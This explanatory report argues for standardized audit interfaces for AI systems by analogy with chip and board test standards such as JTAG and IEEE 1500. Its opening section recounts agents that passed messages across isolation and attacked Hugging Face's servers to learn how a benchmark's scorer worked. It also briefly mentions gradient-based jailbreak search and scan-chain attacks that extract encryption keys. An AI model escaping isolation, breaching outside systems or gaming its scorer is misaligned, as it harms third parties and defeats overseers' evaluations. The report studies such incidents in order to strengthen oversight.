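# Standardized audit interfaces for AI systems: lessons from design for testability in electronics

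## Why outside evaluators need a defined way into an AI system

An audit interface is the defined set of technical functions through which an external evaluator can test an AI system. The evaluator may be a private firm, a university group or a government body outside the company that built the system. Outsiders already test AI systems in many ways, from typing questions into a public chatbot to working inside a developer's offices, but those who work inside have to negotiate what they can access. Anthropic, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what information such embedded evaluators should have access to. A law that required an audit interface would have to specify what it contains. The makers of chips and circuit boards, who agreed on standards for built-in test access decades ago, had to balance testers'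 access against trade secrets, security and cost in a similar way.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues to how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July (Fortune, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026) and agreed terms with outside investigators on 29 July.

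Three people carried out the investigation: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, under contract to METR. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how far they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last of these. Everything else was out of scope, including whether the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and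 planned fixes were adequate.

Within those limits OpenAI was generous. It gave the team about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, 1.2 million entries from the message board, and roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It also let nine of its researchers answer questions. But the investigators could not query the main model, an internal research prototype that made up about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That may well have been prudent, but it meant that the team could study only what the agents had done, without changing the circumstances to see what else they would do. METR lists among the topics it did not cover whether the agents would have engaged in more severely harmful behaviour under different conditions, and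 it is hard to see how transcripts alone could settle that.

OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the team's private report, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

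The choice of data probably mattered more than the redactions. For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had touched the main message board. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as the visits went on. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent that did much of the organising. They might never have found this out if the inquiry had stopped after the two planned days.

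Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the arrangement, in which three people worked for six days on pre-agreed questions without querying the main model, as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved even after serious incidents. They call it the sole external investigation, which is correct only if one excludes the advisers OpenAI engaged itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions these advisers, who included the security firm CrowdStrike. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, but the two judgements are compatible because METR seems to be comparing it with the usual alternative, no outside investigation at all. METR also says it worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from calling in outsiders next time, which an investigator with a right of access would have less reason to fear.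 It says this worry affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

Terms of access and publication differ widely, even for the same evaluator within one year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only one document to work from when they assessed part of Anthropic's safety case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. Days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. Even with deep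 access, evaluators may be unable to publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

None of this is unique to METR. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who share non-public information usually do so through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting evaluation.

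### What a language model computes

What an evaluator could access depends on how a language model works. The model operates on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

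In between, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. A large model has billions of weights, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. The numbers that come out of each layer are called activations, and they change with the input.

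The last layer gives every token i a score z_i, which engineers call a logit. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The log-probability is the logarithm of p_i. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the tokens' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the answer. This can save a tester many attempts. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the text will need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. A tester who knows the exact wording to look for and can obtain its log-probabilities can add them up in a single pass and get about −9.2, the natural logarithm of one in 10,000.

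A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the log-probability of a dangerous reply, would change if each weight or input number changed very slightly. Training consists largely of repeatedly computing gradients of an error measure and moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples to change how a finished model behaves. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, and a version without this training is called a helpful-only model. An evaluator can also fine-tune a model to comply with such requests, to find out whether it still has an ability it refuses to display.

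Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text is made of tokens like any other output, and it may not faithfully describe the model's computation. But developers often withhold the raw version from customers or show a summary, so outside evaluators have to ask for it.

Customers usually use a model as part of a larger system. That system also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text), filters that block certain requests or replies, and tools such as web search or a place to run code. The Hugging Face case shows why these other parts matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch hacking, for the evaluation. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked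 many of the agents' actions, though testing this was out of scope. The investigators then ran into the same filters when they used Sol to read the transcripts, and OpenAI had to turn them off again.

An evaluator who gets a refusal from the public product does not know whether the model or a filter produced it. An evaluator who tests only the bare model may report a danger that no customer could bring about. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone draws a conclusion about the whole system from one component. They would also audit computing hardware and how a company makes decisions, because harm can arise from a model that the company never releases, as it did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

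### Four kinds of access

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. With enough queries, the evaluator can still run a basic fairness test by sending a classifier cases from two groups of people and comparing its average predictions for each group.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations, and the term covers a wide range of access. Goyal and colleagues arrange access on a scale from the output alone, to logits or log-probabilities, to the activations of the last hidden layer, and then inward layer by layer to the first. One of their example tests checks whether the audit evidence is honest, meaning that the developer reported the model's real response to a query and did not substitute its response to a different input. They find that access to internal signals is decisive for this test.

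White-box access means full access to a model's internals, including its weights, activations and gradients. It lets an evaluator use gradients to search systematically for text that gets the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. With black-box access, the same search is mostly trial and error.

The fourth kind, outside-the-box access, consists of access to information about the system, namely its training data, code, documents and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and how the company allocates its computing power, and to interview staff. An evaluator who has the training data can check whether it contains the questions from a published benchmark. If it does, a high score may reflect little more than memory.

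These four kinds of access are not successive levels. The Hugging Face investigators had extensive outside-the-box access, black-box access to the secondary model with its filters off, and no access to the model that did most of the damage. Experiments can also combine different kinds of access. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) did not. The result favours deeper access, but this comparison alone does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. A law that required only "white-box access" would not cover the training data.

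### Auditability as a property of the system

In an audit, somebody independent examines evidence about a system and reaches a judgement. Auditability is a property the system has or lacks before the audit begins. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as the characteristics, processes and design features that make an audit possible, such as traceable data and accessible logs. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which means making the system's workings understandable to people. By this definition, a model can be auditable even if nobody can explain why it produced a given answer, provided that an outsider can test it systematically against a standard.

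The transcripts at OpenAI's offices had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for the agents' individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of every action within its limits of time and computing power. The investigators had to devise their own method for estimating these times, which they checked against twenty exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. A system designed for audits would keep the exact times where evaluators could read them immediately. Similarly, investigators might still have been able to query the main model after it was shut down if OpenAI had planned to keep a sealed copy for them to use under guard.

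Brundage and colleagues cite several precedents for giving outsiders controlled access to confidential material: financial auditors, prospective buyers of a company, penetration testers (people a firm hires to attack its own systems) and product-testing laboratories. Verma and colleagues compare AI auditing with auditing in finance, healthcare and software. These comparisons mostly concern the relationship between the auditor and the company. Electronics is a useful addition because its engineers had to decide what to build into the product itself so that a tester could reach its interior.

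Controllability is how easily a tester can set a point inside a circuit to a chosen value. Observability is how easily the tester can read the value at that point. A modern chip has far more internal points than pins, and testers can't touch a probe to most of them once the chip is packaged. Designers therefore have to build in access beforehand, through techniques such as scan chains and boundary scan. This requires extra circuitry, and a thief may be able to use the same access.

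The two ideas carry over well to AI. Reading an activation or a log-probability is observation, while writing a prompt, overwriting an activation or fine-tuning the weights is control. The Hugging Face team could observe a great deal about the main model's behaviour but control nothing. The comparison is weaker for interpreting what the tester reads, because a chip's designers can work out the correct value at an internal point for a given test, but nobody has a specification that lists the correct value of an activation.

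## How electronics built test access into chips and boards

The most thorough way to test a digital chip from outside is to apply every possible combination of inputs and check the output each time. As McCluskey notes in *Exhaustive and Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing*, this requires no assumptions about the circuit's internal structure. It is practical for small circuits. A circuit with 20 inputs has 2^20 combinations, about a million, and a tester that applies one every nanosecond finishes in about a millisecond. But each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Kreuwels estimated in *Philips Technical Review* in 1975 that testing 64 inputs at that speed would take no less than 300 years, and applying all 2^64 combinations would take about 585 years.

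Memory makes chips harder to test. Most chips contain storage elements, called flip-flops or latches, each of which holds one bit between ticks of the chip's clock. The output therefore depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one. A circuit with 25 inputs and 50 storage elements has 2^75 combinations of input and stored state, or about 3.8 × 10^22. Testing them all at one per nanosecond would take 1.2 million years, even if the tester could put the circuit into each state instantly.

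Engineers stopped trying to test everything. They listed the defects they wanted to catch and added circuitry that let a tester reach the places where those defects might be.

### Fault models and fault coverage

A fault model is a list of the ways a circuit might be defective. The best-known model consists of stuck-at faults. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' *Standard Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture* (IEEE, 2001) defines a stuck-at fault as a failure that fixes a connection at 0 or 1, whatever the circuitry driving it does.

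An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. It has three connections, two inputs and an output, and each could be stuck at 0 or at 1, so the model contains six faults. If the tester applies 1 and 1, the gate should output 1. It will output 0 if any of the three connections is stuck at 0, so this one pattern detects three faults. If the tester applies 0 and 1, the gate should output 0, but it will output 1 if the first input or the output is stuck at 1, so this pattern detects two more. Fault coverage is the number of detected faults divided by the number of modelled faults, which is now 5/6, or 83%. A third pattern, 1 and 0, detects the last fault and brings coverage to 100%.

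That saves only one pattern compared with an exhaustive test. But the number of stuck-at faults grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, while the number of input combinations grows exponentially. A circuit with 10,000 connections has 20,000 stuck-at faults, assuming only one occurs at a time, and a single pattern can detect many of them. The model also gives the test specific faults to look for. To check whether the output of a 32-input AND gate is stuck at 0, a tester has to set all 32 inputs to 1. A random pattern would do this about once in 4.3 billion attempts, but software that has the circuit diagram can work out the right pattern immediately.

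Coverage of 100% means only that the test would catch every fault in the model. Connections can also short together or switch too slowly, and IEEE's *Design for testability* lists separate models for these, called bridging and transition faults. No test of this kind can find a mistake in the design itself. In its guide to custom chips for spacecraft, NASA gives the example of a counter. Stuck-at tests can confirm that its eight registers are wired according to the schematic, but they can't show that the circuit in the schematic overflows at the right count. Designers have to write functional tests for that, based on what the chip is supposed to do. When NASA wrote the guide, software could generate stuck-at tests automatically but not functional ones.

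### Scan chains

A test pattern is useful only if the tester can apply it. Suppose a chip contains a 50-bit counter, and the tester wants to check the connection that switches on its top bit. Counting up from zero to that point takes 2^49 clock cycles, or six and a half days at a billion cycles per second. With scan design, the tester can write the required value straight into the counter.

NASA's guide describes the basic circuit. The designer places a multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two sources, in front of each flip-flop. In normal mode, the flip-flop receives data from the chip's own logic. In test mode, it receives the value held by the flip-flop before it, so the flip-flops form a line called the scan chain. Bits enter the start of the chain through one pin and leave the end through another. At each clock tick in test mode, every bit moves one place along.

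A four-bit counter illustrates the procedure. Its flip-flops are A, B, C and D, where A holds the most significant bit and the chain runs from A to D. In normal mode the counter adds one at each tick. The tester wants to check the carry into A, which occurs when the count goes from 0111 to 1000.

| Clock tick | Mode | Bit shifted in | A B C D after the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test | 1 | 1 ? ? ? |
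| 2 | Test | 1 | 1 1 ? ? |
| 3 | Test | 1 | 1 1 1 ? |
| 4 | Test | 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | Normal | none | 1 0 0 0 |
| 6 to 9 | Test | the next pattern | the next pattern |

The tester sends D's bit first because it has the furthest to travel. After four ticks the counter holds 0111. The tester switches to normal mode for one tick, and the counter adds one. Then the tester returns to test mode and reads 0, 0, 0, 1 from D's end of the chain. If the carry connection were stuck at 0, A would not have changed, and the tester would read 0, 0, 0, 0.

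The next pattern shifts in while the previous result shifts out, so a test with p patterns and a chain of n flip-flops takes p(n + 1) + n ticks. That is nine ticks for the single pattern here and 51,050 for a thousand patterns on the 50-bit counter. Designers can shorten the test by splitting a long chain into several that shift at the same time.

Scan also makes test patterns much easier to find. The software can treat every flip-flop as both an input pin and an output pin, so the circuit with 25 inputs and 50 storage elements becomes one with 75 inputs and no memory. There are still 2^75 input combinations, but the software needs patterns only for the faults in the model, and the tester can set up any of those patterns in 50 clock ticks.

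NASA's guide compares the versions that several companies developed from the 1970s onwards. IBM and Nippon Electric put the chain in the path of the chip's normal data, but each clocked it differently. Sperry Univac used a separate register that could take a snapshot of, say, 64 internal points while the chip kept running. Fujitsu gave each latch an address, as in a computer's memory, instead of using a chain.

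Scan is still the usual method, but points deep in complex logic can remain hard to set or read even when every flip-flop is in a chain (Paria, Ferdous and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Test Efficiency through Automated ATPG-Aware Lightweight Scan Instrumentation*). In one scoring system for this difficulty, an input pin has a controllability score of 1 and an output pin has an observability score of 0, and the scores rise as a point becomes harder to set or read. Designers usually add dedicated test points where the scores are highest. Paria and colleagues instead attached a little extra logic to existing flip-flops, which reduced the number of test patterns by about 31% on standard benchmark circuits.

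### How circuit boards lost their probes

A company that solders chips onto a circuit board has to check for faulty connections, such as a solder joint that has failed to make contact or two neighbouring wires that are shorted together. Texas Instruments' *A Look at Boundary Scan From a Designer's Perspective* (1994) describes two older ways of checking. A functional test uses only the board's edge connector, so it becomes very long on a complex board and rarely pinpoints the defect. An in-circuit test presses the board against a "bed of nails", an array of probes that touch the wiring between the chips.

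Bed-of-nails testers worked well as long as their probes could reach the contacts on a board. Until the late 1980s, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *IEEE 1149 Boundary Scan Test*, most boards carried chips with exposed pins that went through the board. Then manufacturers moved to surface mounting, which hid many of the contacts under the chip. Wires also became narrower, and some ran through the inner layers of the board. Even where a probe could still touch a wire, the tester had to get the chip at one end to output a known value, which could take a long sequence of inputs on a complex chip.

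According to IEEE's 2001 text, chip buyers also typically could not find out how the vendor tested a component. Some chips had self-test modes that the vendor had not documented, so board makers could not use them.

In 1985 several European companies, including Philips, formed the Joint European Test Action Group to work on the problem. North American members joined in 1986, and the group became the Joint Test Action Group, or JTAG. *Boundary Scan*, a set of University of Cincinnati lecture slides, lists two competing test buses that IBM and its partners proposed that year. JTAG published a series of proposals and in 1988 offered the last of them to an IEEE committee that was already working on test standards. The committee accepted it, and JTAG's technical subcommittee became the core of the IEEE working group. The standard, IEEE 1149.1, which engineers now also call JTAG, was approved on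 15 February 1990 (IEEE, 1993).

### How IEEE 1149.1 works

JTAG's solution was to build circuits into the chips that do the job of probes. Each pin has a boundary-scan cell next to it, which holds one bit. In normal use, signals pass through the cell unchanged. In a test, the cell can record the value at the pin or replace it with one the tester chooses. The cells form a chain around the edge of the chip, so the tester can fill and read them like an internal scan chain.

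To test the wires between two chips, whatever the chips normally do, the tester loads values into the output cells of one and reads the input cells of the other. Ten patterns are enough for 1,000 wires. The tester can give each wire its own binary number, leaving out all zeros and all ones, and send the numbers down all the wires in parallel, one digit per pattern. A wire stuck at one value will then produce at least one wrong digit. So will a pair of shorted wires, because their numbers differ in at least one digit.

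The tester communicates with the chip through a test access port, which has four pins and sometimes a fifth:

- TCK, the test clock, runs separately from the chip's own clock, so the tester can shift data while the chip is working.
- TMS, test mode select, steers the test circuitry from one step to the next.
- TDI, test data in, receives instructions and data one bit at a time.
- TDO, test data out, returns the results.
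- TRST*, which is usually optional, resets the test circuitry.

A board designer can connect the TDO pin of each chip to the TDI pin of the next and share the clock and mode signals among all of them. Four connections then reach every chip in the line, however many there are.

A controller with 16 states sits behind the port. At each tick of TCK, it moves to one of two next states, depending on whether TMS is 0 or 1. One branch of states handles instructions and the other handles data. Each branch has the same main steps: capture the present values, shift bits through, and update. New values take effect only at the update, so the bits moving through the chain do not disturb the chip. From the idle state, the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0 on TMS leads to the state for shifting an instruction, and 1, 0, 0 leads to the state for shifting data.

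The instruction register determines which test the chip performs and which data register lies between TDI and TDO. Every chip needs at least two data registers, the boundary-scan register and a one-bit bypass register. To test the wiring, the tester first shifts the instruction PRELOAD into the chips and then shifts the first pattern into their boundary cells, while the chips keep working normally. Next it shifts in EXTEST, and the output cells immediately drive the pattern onto the wires. The input cells capture what arrives, and the tester shifts out the result and compares it with the pattern it sent.

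The 2001 IEEE standard divides test instructions into public ones, which anyone who buys the chip can use, and private ones for the manufacturer. It requires only four instructions.

| Instruction | Status | Function |
|---|---|---|
| BYPASS | Mandatory | Sends test data through a single bit, so that the tester can skip the chip |
| SAMPLE | Mandatory | Records the signals at the pins while the chip works normally |
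| PRELOAD | Mandatory | Loads the boundary cells in advance without disturbing the chip |
| EXTEST | Mandatory | Drives the loaded values onto the board's wires and captures what arrives |
| INTEST | Optional | Applies patterns to the chip's own logic, at low speed |
| RUNBIST | Optional | Starts the chip's built-in self-test |
| IDCODE | Mandatory only if the chip has an identification register | Reads the identification code |
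| CLAMP, HIGHZ | Optional | Hold the chip's outputs at chosen values, or switch them off |
| Private instructions | Up to the manufacturer | Whatever the manufacturer wants, with no duty to document it |

A manufacturer must include the four mandatory instructions to claim that a chip conforms to the standard. All four concern the chip's pins and the wires outside it. The standard recommends that a chip support INTEST or RUNBIST, but it does not require manufacturers to let buyers test the chip's interior. Manufacturers can use private instructions to reach their own internal scan chains through the same port, and they need only identify the codes that would be hazardous. A hazardous code might turn inputs into outputs and damage neighbouring chips on a board. This division between public and private instructions protects the manufacturer's secrets to some extent, but attackers can still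 get in through an undocumented instruction.

Much of the standard specifies how a chip must behave when something fails. If the TMS connection breaks, the pin must act as if it were receiving a constant 1, and five clock ticks of 1 return the controller to its reset state, in which the chip works normally. Any unassigned instruction code must act as BYPASS, so no code produces an undefined response. The original standard required a code of all zeros to select EXTEST, so a TDI pin stuck at 0 could accidentally put a chip into test mode and take it out of service. The 2001 revision corrected this by dropping the requirement and advising against using that code for any instruction that disrupts normal operation.

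BYPASS saves time. IEEE gives the example of a tester that needs only chip 57 on a board of 100. If each chip had 200 boundary cells, a full pass through the chain would take 20,000 clock ticks. With the other 99 chips in bypass, it would take 299.

### Identification codes and description files

The tester also has to identify the chips on the board. Some chips have an identification register, which holds a 32-bit code containing the manufacturer, part number and version. After a reset, a chip automatically connects its identification register if it has one and its bypass register if it does not. The identification code always starts with a 1 and the bypass register with a 0, so a tester can list the chips in the chain without prior information about them. IEEE calls this blind interrogation.

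Reading a chip's identification code is a good way to catch a wrong part or an outdated version. But the code is the same for every chip of a given type and version, and a counterfeiter could copy it. IEEE (2013) added an optional code for tracking individual chips.

A file written in the Boundary-Scan Description Language, or BSDL, contains the information that the code lacks: how many boundary cells the chip has, which cell belongs to which pin, and which binary code selects which instruction. Kenneth Parker and Stig Oresjo proposed the language in 1990, and IEEE approved it in 1994. By 2001 it was so widely used that IEEE made it the required form of documentation. With the BSDL file for each chip and a list of the connections on the board, software can generate the whole wiring test.

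A BSDL file covers only a chip's test features. It describes the edge of the chip in full detail but omits what the logic inside does, so a manufacturer can publish it without revealing the design. However, testing depends on the file being correct. Texas Instruments stresses validating both the file and the port, and its paper recommends tools that test the scan path before using it to test anything else. In 2013 IEEE added a second language, for test procedures, because a description of a chip's structure does not include the steps needed to prepare a complicated chip for a test.

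### Why firms adopted the standard without a law

Chip makers did not have to build in test access. IEEE standards carry a notice that their use is "wholly voluntary". Boundary scan spread mainly because it saved money for the companies that assembled boards, which were the chip makers' customers.

In one example from Texas Instruments' paper, a user cut the time needed to separate assembly faults from design faults in a prototype from six weeks to two days. In another, the number of test points fell from 40 to 4, which can allow a smaller board with fewer layers. A cheap adapter for an ordinary computer could do work that had required expensive test equipment. Texas Instruments sold boundary-scan chips and chose these cases to make its point, so they are better evidence of what was possible than of what was typical.

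The burden fell first on chip designers, who had to find room for the extra circuitry and pins. NASA's guide acknowledges that they often hesitated for this reason, and that the penalties may appear to outweigh the benefits for a single chip. It argues that the balance usually changes once one counts every stage of assembly and testing over the system's life. A chip maker collected the savings from those later stages only if it also made boards, but its customers could ask for the feature. Texas Instruments advised board designers to specify boundary scan in their custom chips and to choose catalogue parts that had it wherever possible. The port was also useful to chip makers for production testing and diagnosing faults.

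A board usually combines chips from several firms, so a test method that worked with only one firm's products would have been much less useful. Texas Instruments considers standardisation key to the technology's broad acceptance. By 1994, it was supported by 22 vendors of custom chips, 12 vendors of programmable logic, 24 vendors of standard components and 14 suppliers of design software. The software became more useful as more chips included the test port, and improvements in the software gave chip makers more reason to add the port to new chips.

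It helped that the standard required little. Many early chips had extra features, such as a way to hold their outputs steady during a test. In 1993 IEEE gave these features the standard names CLAMP and HIGHZ but left them optional. All the new features in the major 2013 revision were optional too, and IEEE expected chips that complied with the previous version to remain compliant, except for one outdated type of cell, which now needed extra documentation. The people who had to follow the rules also voted on them. According to IEEE's working-group page, 67 of 78 voters (about 86%) approved the 2013 revision, which needed 75%.

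### The diagnostic port in cars

Car makers also build a test port into their products, but in the United States they do so because regulators require it. When cars first got computers in the early 1980s, the diagnostic system might only switch on a warning light. Manufacturers that offered a connector each used their own shape and pin layout. From 1996, all new light-duty vehicles had to have a standard port, known as OBD-II. The car must detect failures that could raise its exhaust emissions above 150% of the standard it originally met. SAE International, an engineering association, defined the connector and many of the codes a scanner uses to request data, so any mechanic or state inspector can use the same equipment on any make of car.

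The difference is probably due to who benefits. A company that could not test its boards lost money, and it could switch to another chip supplier. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people who neither buy nor sell the car, and they had no such influence over its manufacturer. An outside evaluator who checks an AI system for dangers to the public is in a position closer to the emissions inspector's than to the board maker's.

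The legal requirement also covers only emissions-related codes and data provided through the port. Manufacturers define their own codes for other functions, and many kept their proprietary connectors alongside the standard one after 1996. An inspector who reads fault codes also depends on the manufacturer more than a boundary-scan tester does, because the manufacturer's software decides whether something counts as a fault. A boundary-scan tester chooses the test pattern and compares the result with the correct answer.

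## How chip test standards handled secrecy, security and cost

IEEE 1149.1 required test access only to the edge of a chip. That was enough when one company designed the whole chip and could test the inside before selling it. But many large chips now contain blocks licensed from other firms, and some of those firms do not want to reveal their designs. The chip maker then has to test circuitry it does not fully understand. Engineers wrote two more standards, IEEE 1500 and IEEE 1687, to help testers reach the inside of such chips. Researchers also found that test access could expose encryption keys. And as chips grew more complex, the time spent testing each one became a serious expense.

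### Testing a block whose design is secret

A system-on-chip combines functions that once needed separate chips, such as a processor and a radio, on one piece of silicon. Engineers call its ready-made blocks cores. *IEEE Standard 1500 Compliance Verification for Embedded Cores* (Benso, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2008) lists three forms in which a supplier can deliver a core: code that describes its logic, a list of its gates and connections, or a finished layout for a particular manufacturing process. A firm that sells finished chips can test each one before shipping it, so the board maker only has to check the wires between them. A core supplier delivers only a design file and has nothing physical to test. The chip maker has to test the core after manufacturing it with the rest of the chip, but usually knows very little about its internal structure.

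IEEE 1500, introduced in 2005 and since revised (IEEE, 2022), deals with this through a wrapper and a description file. The wrapper is a ring of test cells around the core, like the boundary-scan cells around a chip. In one mode, the cells isolate the core from its neighbours, so the tester can send inputs to it and read its outputs as if it were a separate chip. In another mode, they test the wires between cores. Like a chip with boundary scan, the wrapper has an instruction register and a bypass.

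The supplier writes the description file in the Core Test Language, or CTL. The file lists the wrapper's signals, their timing and the test patterns. The supplier has the full design, so it can run software that finds patterns for the faults in its fault model and calculates the correct response to each. It sends these patterns and responses to the chip maker as strings of zeros and ones, so the chip maker doesn't need to see the circuit. The chip maker's software works out how to deliver each pattern from the chip's pins to the core's terminals, and the tester compares the results with the correct responses.

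A supplier can comply at two levels, by delivering either a core with the wrapper built in or a bare core with a CTL file that contains enough information for the chip maker to add one. The standard does not cover the test methods inside the core, so the supplier can choose its own scan chains or self-tests and keep the details private.

This arrangement protects the design, but the chip maker has to trust the supplier's choice of tests. It can confirm that a core passes all the patterns in the file, but not calculate what share of possible faults those patterns would detect, because that requires the list of internal connections. *Embedded Core Test Generation Using Broadcast Test Architecture and Netlist Scrambling* proposes a compromise in which the supplier scrambles that list before handing it over. Chip makers can then write their own patterns and measure the patterns' fault coverage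 with a modified simulator. An external evaluator who could run only the AI developer's tests would have the same problem and would need some way to add new ones.

A core also cannot be kept fully secret from someone who can test it freely. That person can set the circuit's internal state, read the response, build up a table of inputs and outputs, and eventually reconstruct the circuit from it. Many researchers have assumed that attackers could do this, but *A Survey on Security Threats and Countermeasures in IEEE Test Standards* (Valea, Da Silva and colleagues, 2019) found only one group that had published a working example.

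The wrapper can also be wrong. IEEE 1500 contains many rules, some very specific and others quite general, and Benso and colleagues warn that designers can easily forget or misunderstand one. They propose checking the grammar of the CTL file first, then whether its contents obey the rules, and finally whether a simulated wrapper behaves as the file describes. The simulation step takes the longest, so it makes sense to catch simple mistakes first. They say that without a systematic method, checking compliance can cost more than designing the core.

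### Reaching instruments inside a chip

Chips also contain small circuits for monitoring and adjustment, which engineers call instruments. They include temperature sensors, voltage monitors, self-test engines and registers that hold settings. Larsson, Murali and Zhang (2021), in *Accessing general IEEE Std. 1687 networks via functional ports*, write that a modern chip can include thousands of them. Designers often add an instrument for one purpose, such as debugging a prototype, but it can remain useful throughout the chip's life if people can still access it.

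CTL can describe a fixed series of patterns, but it can't describe a procedure that decides what to do next from the results so far, or the network that connects the instruments. IEEE 1687 added the Instrument Connectivity Language (ICL), which describes the network, and the Procedural Description Language (PDL), which describes the steps for using each instrument.

Ghani Zadegan, Ingelsson and colleagues, in *Reusing and Retargeting On-Chip Instrument Access Procedures in IEEE P1687*, compare the two methods using a temperature sensor. To use the sensor, a tester sets its "enable" signal to 1, waits ten clock cycles and reads the temperature as a four-bit number. Under the older method, an engineer had to write out the exact bits to shift through the chip's test port. If the designer then added a second sensor to the same chain, the four-bit string became eight bits long, and the engineer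 had to rewrite the commands for the first sensor even though it had not changed. A PDL procedure refers only to the sensor's own terminals, and software uses the ICL map to work out the bits. If the designer adds a second sensor, the map has to be updated, but the engineer can reuse the first sensor's procedure as written.

A chain through every instrument would be very slow, so IEEE 1687 lets the tester change the chain's length using gates called segment insertion bits, or SIBs. Shifting a 1 into a SIB adds the instrument behind it to the chain, and shifting in a 0 bypasses that instrument. On a chip with 1,000 ten-bit instruments, each behind its own SIB, one pass through the chain takes 11,000 clock ticks with every gate open. With one gate open it takes 1,010, mostly for the SIBs themselves. If the designer instead puts the instruments into ten groups of 100, with another SIB in front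 of each group, the tester can reach a single instrument with a chain of only 120 bits, but has to open the gates in two steps.

The standard describes how to reach instruments "without defining the instruments or their features themselves" (IEEE, 2014). It can therefore accommodate instruments that nobody had thought of when the committee wrote it, but it does not guarantee that a chip contains any particular instrument, such as a temperature sensor. Agreement was slow even on this limited subject. IEEE authorised the project in March 2006 and approved the standard in November 2014.

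Some chips have no dedicated test port, so Larsson and colleagues designed a small translator that would let a tester reach the instruments through an ordinary connection such as USB. *RESCUE* (Jenihhin, Hamdioui and colleagues, 2019) points out that the network may also contain design errors and manufacturing defects, like any other circuit, so engineers need ways to test it too.

### How test access exposed encryption keys

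A cipher such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambles its input in a series of rounds. The result after one round is only lightly scrambled, but outsiders normally see only the final output. Yang, Wu and Karri (2004), in *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Data Encryption Standard*, showed that a scan chain removes this protection. An attacker can run the chip normally for part of the encryption, then switch it to test mode and shift out the intermediate result. By comparing these results for inputs they choose, the attacker can work out the key.

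This is so damaging because it leaves an attacker far fewer possibilities to check. The newer Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) can use a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. But after one round, an attacker can study the effect of each eight-bit piece of the key separately. *Test Versus Security* (Da Rolt, Das and colleagues, 2014) notes that each piece has only 256 possible values to simulate. With 16 pieces, the attacker has to consider at most 4,096 possibilities. Valea and colleagues report that the attack needs 512 chosen inputs on average.

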